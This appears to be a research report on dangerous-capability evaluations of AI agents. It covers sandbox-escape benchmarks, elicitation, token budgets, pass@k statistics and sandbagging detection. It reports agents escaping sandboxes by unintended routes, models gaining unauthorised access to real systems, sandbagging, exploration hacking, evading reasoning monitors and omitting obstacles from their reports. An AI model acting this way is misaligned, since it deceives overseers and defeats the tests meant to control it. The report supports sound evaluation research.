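While developing the test, Marchand and colleagues discovered four escapes that bypassed the weaknesses they had planted. In two, agents logged in to the virtual machine with default credentials that the designers had not replaced. In the other two, agents exploited a different kernel flaw from the intended one, since an old kernel chosen for one flaw can contain several. In one of these, Opus 4.5 had a ready-made program for the intended attack but used another flaw anyway.

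The researchers closed all four routes and read the records of successful escapes to look for other routes. An automatic check for the flag would not have revealed them, because the flag is the same whichever route an agent takes.

These four routes are more direct evidence than the scores that an agent can find means it was not given. Nobody had planted them, and security specialists had built the environment to leave only one way out. The two login routes are especially strong evidence, because the virtual machine was the layer that was supposed to have no known vulnerabilities. However, the test's prompt demanded an escape, and isolated cases do not show how often agents find such routes. Accidents of this kind have also had consequences outside the laboratory. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models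 had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

### How quickly the results went out of date

Marchand and colleagues tested five newer models soon after releasing the benchmark in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, solved every task at least once, including the five at levels 4 and 5 that no earlier model had solved.

It still failed 14 of its 90 runs, for a success rate of 84%. In all 14, the sandbox stopped working, usually early in the run, and the agent could do nothing more. Such crashes had not appeared in the original tests. Marchand and colleagues attribute them to the longer runs and to stronger models attempting complex exploits that can crash the system. These failures are poor evidence that the model could not escape, but they were not simply bad luck, because the agent's own actions had probably caused the crashes.

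For comparison, the update gives Opus 4.5 a success rate of 56%, but the original results put it at 49%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The 49% is the share of runs that succeeded, so it should be compared with Mythos Preview's 84%. The 56% may be the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, since 10 of 18 tasks would be 55.6%. If so, it should be compared with Mythos Preview's 100%. The newer model did far better on either measure.

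Part of the gain may come from the larger token budget. The newer models had 100 million tokens per run, forty times as many as the older ones, and success had risen with budget throughout the original tests. But Claude Opus 4.6 had the same budget as Mythos Preview and failed 31 of its 90 runs, 20 of them after a crash, so budget alone cannot explain Mythos Preview's result. Rerunning Opus 4.5 with the larger budget would show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

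Once the best model solves every task in a test, the test can no longer distinguish it from stronger models. The public tasks also involve only known weaknesses, so even a perfect score does not show whether an agent could find a new one.

### Searching without a list of tasks

SandboxEscapeBench tests for a harm its designers had in mind, and they noticed the unforeseen routes only because those routes led to the same flag. An agent might have abilities that no existing task would reveal. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) try to find such abilities by having one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". A single model can play both roles.

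The scientist sees a random sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a program with instructions and a scoring method. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty to the subject's performance. The system then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in its archive, and the scientist discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times. The system records a task in the archive as a capability if the subject consistently solves it and as a failure if it consistently does not.

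With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. The tasks ranged from writing code to interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to apply, in sequence, three simple changes to a sentence. Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scores, although the scoring model was slightly too lenient and less reliable on the hardest tasks.

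About a fifth of the proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from complete. The results also depend heavily on the scientist, the model that invents the tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented them for GPT-4o, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks, many of them more abstract or unusual. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. The number of tasks is a poor measure of how much a model can do for the same reasons, and particularly because it includes tasks the model failed.

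The main limitation for testing an agent with tools is that every task consisted of text and a single answer. The subject had no tools and no surroundings to explore, so it could not discover an affordance. Later work also generates tasks automatically, but in other ways. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) has a model write new families of tasks based on how difficult earlier ones proved. *SkillMentor* comes closer to what a test of tools would need. An agent first explores a set of web services, and a model then turns the record of its calls into realistic tasks that the same sequences of calls could solve. The tasks come from combinations that an agent has tried, so nobody has to think of them beforehand.

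Both approaches may miss the most worrying combination of tools, because a model is good at proposing tasks that resemble ones people have written about, and that combination may be one nobody has described. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, the tasks that an agent set itself followed the patterns of its training data, and the agent sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded that it was done.

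Evaluators could reduce this problem by combining the methods. They could let an agent explore without a task, list everything that appeared in its input, and then test it again with a hint about each item it ignored. Engländer and colleagues' results suggest that there would be many ignored items, since their agents regularly passed over a complete solution. The tests would still miss items that never appeared in the agent's input, which a stronger model might find without help.

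## How harness, budget and repeated attempts change the result

The result of any test depends on how the evaluator runs the agent. With the same tools, an agent may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, or it may run out of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a few steps before the end. Elicitation is the search for the settings that give the best performance. The evaluator keeps the agent's tools fixed and varies the prompt, harness, memory, token budget, number of attempts and method of choosing among the attempts.

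A search for the best settings usually misses them, so the score understates what the agent can do. But picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates it. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and the agent has a 50% chance of completing each of 20 tasks with any of them. The best of the ten scores will average about 67% through luck alone. Evaluators therefore choose the settings on one set of tasks and report the score on another.

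### METR's guidelines of 2024

METR's 2024 example guidelines were an early attempt to make this search systematic. They were meant to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, because users will try many prompts and a thief could retrain a stolen model. Evaluators were to start with a competent agent, trained at least to follow instructions and use tools, with a harness that let it reason in writing, run commands and manage long tasks. They would improve the agent on a development set of tasks, then run it on a separate test set.

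The most demanding requirement was to read every failed run on the test set and work out why it failed. METR sorted failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures say little about ability, and a small fix removes them on nearly all tasks. Examples are refusals, crashes, a harness that cuts off the instructions, and an agent that gives up with most of its tokens left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
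- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example, but one that checks less may make more mistakes.

Evaluators had to correct spurious failures even on the test set, either by repairing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. Real failures counted against the agent once the evaluators had made an honest effort to fix them on the development set. Evaluators could treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures. They had to declare at the end that they knew of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally another team would later try to prove them wrong.

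Under METR's recommendations, GPT-5.2's 27% on SandboxEscapeBench would not be a final result, because METR would class most of the model's early stopping and requests for authorisation as spurious. Evaluators would have to overcome this behaviour and rerun the tasks. Counting the affected runs as successes seems too generous, since an agent that refuses at the first step might have failed at a later one anyway. METR called its recommendations informed guesses, and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as described.

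### The AI Security Institute's approach

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* requires researchers to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the tuning. They also have to fix glaring failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that could plausibly help. They report both the techniques that helped and those that didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

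AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. The same model can therefore produce one result for a novice who types a simple request and another for a well-funded group that builds its own harness.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends roughly two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators that includes AISI. Evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning, and should record what they changed, why, and what effect it had. The guidance mainly concerns simpler tests than those for agents, but the network expects many of the practices to carry over.

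With agents, it is hard to get enough tasks. SandboxEscapeBench has 18, so the final set would contain only four or five, and one unusual task could move the score by 20 points or more. AISI's protocol gives better evidence that a particular change helped. METR's guidelines go further in estimating what a more determined team could achieve, but they require more judgement from the evaluator.

### Prompt, harness and memory

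Improving a prompt often means supplying missing information, such as how the tools work, today's date or how many tokens remain. Because the best wording differs between models, the International Network accepts different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance, as long as the scoring stays the same. It also asks evaluators to report the model's reasoning setting, which strongly affected how often gpt-oss-120b used planted solutions. The company hosting the model can also affect the result, because some hosts compress a model or shorten its context window.

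The harness can have a larger effect. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, to compare the strongest model of the time in a minimal harness with the strongest model in the best harness that outside developers had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A new model in a minimal harness usually did not match the best agent built on the previous generation of models.

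The gap had narrowed in AISI's most recent tests, which covered models released up to October 2025. AISI could not tell whether harnesses now matter less, the test had become too easy, or developers needed more time to build harnesses for the newest models. The 2026 experiments with MM-ToolSandBox suggest that the right harness depends on the model, since offering the same tools in the form of code helped Claude 4.5 Sonnet but hurt Kimi 2.6. An evaluator who tunes a harness on one model and uses it for all of them may rank the models incorrectly.

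When the record of a task outgrows the context window, the harness has to drop old material or summarize it, which evaluators call compaction. Otherwise, a larger token budget is of little use to the agent. A summary that is too short may omit a password the agent found earlier, while one that is too long leaves little room for new work.

### Larger token budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger budgets than usual on private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newest models, from November 2025, benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the typical size, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

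Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, as it did on SandboxEscapeBench. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the model. But models in the same type of harness gained different amounts, so at least part of the gain came from the model. Each attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, but evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several attempts at each.

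AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the comparison to other subjects. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

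Longer tasks also need more tokens. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, or slightly more slowly. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These figures rise too steeply to fit its own result, which implies that a task taking a 40-hour week should need at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. They are best treated as loose illustrations, but a fixed token budget still cuts off the longest tasks first.

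The token budget affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80% reliability on hacking tasks, AISI estimates that the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizon was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A token cap set to save money can therefore make the field's progress look slower than it is.

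AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many steps, show how token budget affects performance on a single long task. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, and that with up to 100 million, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. For several older models, the results beyond 10 million tokens come from only five runs each.

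AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the whole of "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts (95% interval 26% to 88%), while GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10 (7% to 65%). Both models can carry out the attack, but ten attempts each are too few to tell which is more reliable. The new version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

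### Several attempts, and how to choose among them

An attacker can try more than once, so evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* runs at a task, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* are all failures. For GPT-5.5's 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

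A simpler method is to substitute the observed 30% for *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which gives 83%. This method underestimates the chance of success on average, while the standard estimate is right on average as long as *k* is no larger than *n*. Both estimates are uncertain when the sample is small. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is between 7% and 65%, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is between about 30% and 99%.

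Evaluators also have to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Suppose an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, and the simpler formula applied to that average gives 97% for five attempts. But extra attempts don't help this agent, so its true pass@5 is still 50%.

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. This is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a stolen password works, but less so for a laboratory procedure, where checking an answer may take weeks. The evaluator then needs another way of choosing, such as a second model that rates the attempts or a majority vote among the answers. A vote works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. But if an agent is right 30% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote among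 five attempts is right only 16% of the time, whereas a perfect check would find a correct answer 83% of the time.

Pass@k also leaves out the consequences of failed attempts. In a real attack, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the defenders, so later attempts may be less likely to succeed than the first.

### What a run of failures can rule out

If an agent fails in every attempt, the pass@k estimate is zero, which is plainly too confident. A better summary is the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures. An agent with success rate *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

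*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Five failures in five attempts are compatible with an agent that succeeds almost half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 25 attempts at the five hardest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench. This puts an upper bound of 11% on its average success rate across those tasks, but the bound for any single task is still 45% because each was attempted only five times.

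The bound accounts only for bad luck. The success rate could be far higher if the agent had a better setup or had not failed deliberately.

Low success rates matter because running an agent many times is cheap. Suppose an agent has a 0.3% chance of completing a dangerous task in one run. A test with five attempts would miss this more than 98% of the time. But an attacker who makes 1,200 independent runs has a chance of

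1 − 0.997^1200 ≈ 97%

of succeeding at least once. At $10 per run, that would cost $12,000. An evaluator would need 998 failures in a row to push the upper bound below 0.3%, for a single task and a single setup.

The 97% figure is correct only if the runs are independent. Suppose instead that the attack always works on 0.3% of computers and never on the rest. Then 1,200 runs against one computer have the same 0.3% chance of success as a single run, because they all succeed or all fail. Real cases probably lie in between, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

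### Agents that share what they find

Independent runs also waste discoveries, because each agent has to complete the whole task by itself. Suppose the 0.3% task has two stages. An agent has a 6% chance of finding a key and, if it finds one, a 5% chance of using it to break in. With 100 independent runs, the chance that at least one agent does both is 26%.

Suppose that 50 agents look for the key and pass it on to 50 others if any of them finds it. The chance that somebody finds it is 95%, and the chance that one of the second group then breaks in is 92%. The chance that both happen is 88%, from the same number of runs. About 150 runs organised this way would match the 97% that takes 1,200 independent runs.

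The gain is this large because sharing preserves partial successes, and it grows with the number of stages. It would be smaller if agents could not easily pass on their findings, or if one agent's false lead misled all the others. Either way, pass@k calculated from separate runs no longer describes the risk. The evaluator has to treat the whole team as one agent with one large budget, and run the team several times.

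### Extrapolating from a small budget

Runs with large budgets are expensive, so evaluators would like to predict their results from cheaper runs. The obvious method is to plot the success rate against the logarithm of the budget and extend the line. To show how much the budget can matter, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which would be a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the budget.

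The same line reaches zero at about 1 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped there would see no successes and have no line to extend. The same happened on "The Last Ones" to anyone who stopped before 30 million tokens. Counting completed steps helps, because an agent makes progress long before it finishes. But the last ten steps may be harder than the first 22, so the count can't reliably be used to predict when the agent will complete the range.

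A line can also flatten, as it did on HealthBench, without any sign of this in the runs with small token budgets. One model's line also doesn't predict the next model's. AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens, yet do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. It is still developing methods to forecast large-budget results from small-budget runs. For now, it tests models at several budgets and checks whether the hardest task they can solve is still getting harder at the largest budget. If so, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

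Irregular proposes a different guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. According to AISI, this cost is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success suits someone who wants successes as cheaply as possible, but it is a less suitable limit when testing for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who wants to break into one particular company may be willing to pay much more.

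### When the tests run out of hard tasks

Better elicitation raises scores, so models solve every task in a test sooner, as Mythos Preview did in SandboxEscapeBench. METR reports time horizons at 50% reliability, mostly on software tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR also guessed how long many of the tasks take humans. In January 2026, it had measured this for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

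A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate does not mean steady progress, because the scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

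Larger budgets worsen the shortage of hard tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without a token cap, success rates on AISI's hacking tasks would be too high to calculate time horizons reliably. The cap makes evaluators underestimate the best models, but they can't remove it without harder tasks, which take experts days to write and to attempt.

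According to Help Net Security, METR estimates that AI's software-engineering capability has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 15 months of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

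Assessments of a model's capabilities can rest on thin evidence. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) concluded that it was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on the model's strong performance on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

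## Models that perform below their ability

A strong harness and a large token budget help only if the model uses them. Some models refuse a task, and some give up with most of their tokens left, as GPT-5.2 often did on SandboxEscapeBench. A model may also sandbag, doing badly on purpose. If evaluators respond by training it on the task, it may avoid the actions the training would reward, leaving nothing to reinforce. In each case the model scores below its ability, and running it longer or more often may not help.

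### Correcting for refusals

Refusals are the easiest of these problems to correct because evaluators can usually see them. OpenAI detects refusals automatically and counts them as successes, which it calls a conservative upper bound on performance (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026, quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*).

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 35 wrongly, and refuses the other 25. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures and 65% if they count as successes. Its ability is somewhere between the two, as long as it tried on every question it answered. If some of the 35 wrong answers were deliberate, its ability could be above 65%. Counting refusals as successes also makes models hard to compare, since a model that refuses more often gets a higher score. The LessWrong post suggests that this may explain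 the few large jumps in Astra's results on biology.

Developers can avoid most refusals by testing a "helpful-only" model, a version that they have trained to follow instructions without refusing.

### Two kinds of bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two purposes of elicitation that need different evidence. (Redwood is a nonprofit that studies AI safety.)

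Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of the model by prompting it, building a harness or fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). A red team, a group that plays the attackers, stands in for the real users. The estimate is an upper bound only if the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try and are individually more skilled. The estimate also holds only while conditions stay the same, so developers need to repeat the test when better harnesses or training methods appear, and they have to keep the model secure so that they can still restrict it. They can't establish this upper bound for an open-weight model, because no red team can stand in for every researcher who might improve it over the following years.

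Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous a model might become if something in its ordinary work unlocks behaviour it did not show in testing. This can happen without anyone trying to misuse the model. For example, an agent might do badly at hacking whenever it recognises a test, then use its full skill inside a real company's network. Even a large red team could miss this because it doesn't know what would unlock the skill. The evaluator therefore needs a version of the model that performs at least as well in the test as the original might in use.

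### Prompting a helpful-only model or fine-tuning on the task

One way to get such a version is to prompt a helpful-only model, which is convenient because the same model can be used for every test. According to Redwood, the argument for this method has three premises: the developer has listed the ways the model might underperform, helpful-only training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely.

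Training can remove only behaviour that shows up during training. A general aversion to harmful tasks will probably show up if the developer includes some harmful tasks. But a model that deliberately underperforms on just a few important tests may behave well throughout training.

Alternatively, evaluators can fine-tune the model on some examples of the dangerous task and test it on others. This works only if a model that underperforms on the test examples also underperforms on the training examples, and if the training removes the underperformance.

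Redwood gives an example of how the first condition can fail. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model underperforms only on the task of colluding with other AI systems. There is a 50% chance that this task lands in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on it.

The second condition fails if the training examples are worse than what the model can do. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might therefore do worse than one that uses its own approach.

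Fine-tuning on the task is the stronger method when good examples exist, because it directly rewards the performance that a sandbagging model would withhold. It takes more work because each dangerous capability needs its own examples and training run.

### Hiding an ability in order to recover it

Evaluators can't tell whether a method recovers a model's full ability unless they know what that ability is. Researchers therefore hide a known ability and try to get it back. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models on two kinds of example. When a problem came with a password, the model learned to give a strong model's answer. When the same kind of problem came without it, the model learned to give a weak model's answer. Supplying the password then shows the full ability, so the researchers can calculate what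 share of the hidden performance a method recovers without it:

share recovered = (score after recovery − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

The researchers used passwords to lock the abilities of models with about 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, in programming, mathematics, critiquing faulty code and the multiple-choice test MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Answers from a weaker model, which were often wrong, recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used.

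Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This needs a way to score answers but no examples. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code criticism but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reinforce.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared more methods on password-locked models. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), by Jang, Falck and colleagues, these were prompts with worked examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on the task. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

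### An audit in which evaluators did not know the answer

In those experiments the researchers knew which model was underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could find this out for itself. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. A second team, which wasn't told which models these were, had 160 hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which it could fine-tune them. The table shows how likely the second team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

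| Model | Sandbagging? | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | yes, on hacking tasks with tools | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | no | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | no | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | no | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second. It probably exaggerated some figures, because it needed 90% on a sandbagging model to win. After the first stage, it concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Yew was a copy, with added layers that did nothing, of a harmless model the team already had for comparison. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

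Fine-tuning on one correct example recovered the full performance of both sandbagging models, although for Oak the researchers found this only afterwards. Training the models not to refuse recovered none of the hidden performance in either. A developer who relied on a helpful-only model made this way could have missed the sandbagging in both models.

The same fine-tuning raised Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, even though Baobab was not sandbagging. A higher score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. This matters less for a release decision, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do, not why it scored low before.

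Evaluators can also check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Taylor and colleagues' team did this with simple classifiers called probes. The probes flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, so the team didn't trust them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

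### When training has nothing to reinforce

Reinforcement learning is the obvious choice when nobody can write good examples, which is likely for abilities beyond those of human experts. But it depends on the model's own attempts. Suppose a model makes a successful attempt once in 100,000 tries, and a training run collects 20,000 attempts. The chance that the run contains even one success is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20000 ≈ 18%

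In the other 82% of runs, training has no successful behavior to reinforce. A model is "exploration hacking" when it avoids good actions to influence its training. Jang and colleagues trained models with 14 billion parameters to do this, to test whether it could work.

One model normally passed about 65% of the tests on a set of programming tasks, but only about 20% when the task contained a sign that it was a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning barely changed the 20% figure, but it restored the ability of a version that had received less training to underperform. In another experiment, a model answered biology questions using a search tool. During reinforcement learning, it used the tool more often, but its answers in the test setting became less accurate.

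Fine-tuning on good examples reversed the underperformance on the programming tasks within about 100 training steps, even though the examples came from a smaller model. This is encouraging for evaluators whose only trusted model is weaker than the one they are testing. However, Jang and colleagues kept only the smaller model's good solutions, and there would be none for a task that no trusted model can do.

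They also added small random changes to the models' parameters. This steadily lowered the programming score in ordinary settings, but in the test setting the score rose before it fell. Such a rise suggests that a model is performing below its ability. Taylor and colleagues got more ambiguous results with a similar method.

### Whether artificial cases resemble real ones

All of these models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why hidden ability might be harder to recover when a model underperforms for some other cause. A password-locked model follows one simple rule, whereas in a real case, whether the model underperforms could depend on the situation in complicated ways. A password-locked model's ability may also be unusually easy to recover, because the researchers had just trained it to perform well when it saw the password.

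Redwood argues that if a model underperforms because it reasons that it should look harmless, training can raise its score by removing that reasoning, wherever it came from. If fine-tuning raised scores in every one of a varied set of artificial cases, that would be fairly strong evidence for this claim.

Greenblatt and colleagues compared tiny models that had learned to underperform from the start with others that learned it after their main training. The first group could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as many examples, so how the ability came to be hidden made a modest difference in this case. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that researchers still have few naturally occurring cases to compare with, and that hidden knowledge was too easy to extract from earlier artificial ones for them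 to be a good test.

The artificial cases are better evidence that a method is unreliable than that it works. Training against refusals and reinforcement learning both failed on models that researchers had built with modest resources, so neither can rule out sandbagging in a stronger model. Fine-tuning succeeded, but this is weaker evidence because real sandbagging may be harder to overcome.

### Models that notice the test

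A model that underperforms only in tests has to recognise them. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. The evidence from 2026 is stronger. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

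OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without detection when testers instructed it to evade monitors. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is "very worried" that Astra underperforms on safety tasks it dislikes. Williams's concern is one researcher's suspicion, and OpenAI's tests don't show whether the model would hide sandbagging without being instructed to. Still, this evidence weakens Redwood's earlier judgement that models were not yet capable enough for targeted sandbagging.

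A model can notice a test without underperforming on it. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI counts metagaming only when the model writes it down. Astra can control its written reasoning better than earlier models, so a low count could mean either that it rarely reasons about grading and monitoring or that it rarely writes that reasoning down.

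Jang and colleagues tested 12 leading models on virology questions. The models could read files that described their supposed training and, in some versions, explained what a high score would lead to. A language model judged that 23.3% of responses showed exploration hacking when the files gave the most information, 18.8% when they gave less and 17.9% when they gave the least. Each rate comes from 240 trials, so the differences could be due to chance. Many models reasoned about the situation without lowering their scores, and Jang and colleagues conclude that current models lack the tendency to act on such reasoning. When a prompt also supplied a plan for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these models can underperform on request.

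The type of task may also matter. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), some models wrote that they intended to sandbag on programming tasks but then produced correct code. The paper suggests that code is harder to get wrong on purpose because it has to run. This offers limited protection, since the models Jang and colleagues trained wrote code that ran but failed the tests.

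*Propensities Please* (2026) measures whether a model is willing to sandbag. It gives an agent harmless data-analysis questions but tells the agent that a high score shows an ability to falsify research and will lead to the removal of capabilities. Because the questions are harmless, evaluators can also measure the agent's score without the claim and see how far the claim lowers it. The result would not show how capable the model is at anything dangerous. A model that doubts the claim may also answer as well as it can.

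### Why agents with tools are harder to test

A long task gives an agent many chances to stop short. Suppose an agent can do all 50 steps of a task, but at each step has a 2% chance of giving up or settling for less. It will finish only 36% of the time (0.98^50). No single step would look suspicious, and the overall result would look like limited skill. The agent's own report may not help explain why it fell short. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the related model Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

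Tools also help an agent discover that it is in a test. Evaluators need to tell an agent to explore in order to find out what it can reach, but that same instruction led OpenClaw to identify AISI by name. An evaluator who removes every clue from the environment may also remove affordances that the agent would have in real use.

Fine-tuning was the most reliable remedy in the experiments, but it is hardest to apply to agents that use tools. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it doesn't show what a model would gain from tools, so evaluators have to train the agent with its tools, on complete records of tool calls. These records are slow to produce, since an expert would need about 20 hours for a single run through a range like "The Last Ones". Taylor and colleagues' team missed Oak because it ran out of time to train any model on a task with tools.

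A demonstration can also give away the answer. In one of Taylor and colleagues' tests, models played noughts and crosses against a program that always played the same way. After training on one game, most models scored close to 100% because they could repeat the moves they had seen. A hacking task with one fixed solution has the same weakness. On Oak's hacking tasks, one example raised the score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The share recovered is 35/13, or about 270%, so most of the gain was probably beyond what the password unlocked. Evaluators can reduce this problem by training on one set of environments and testing on others, but then they again depend on the agent underperforming in both.

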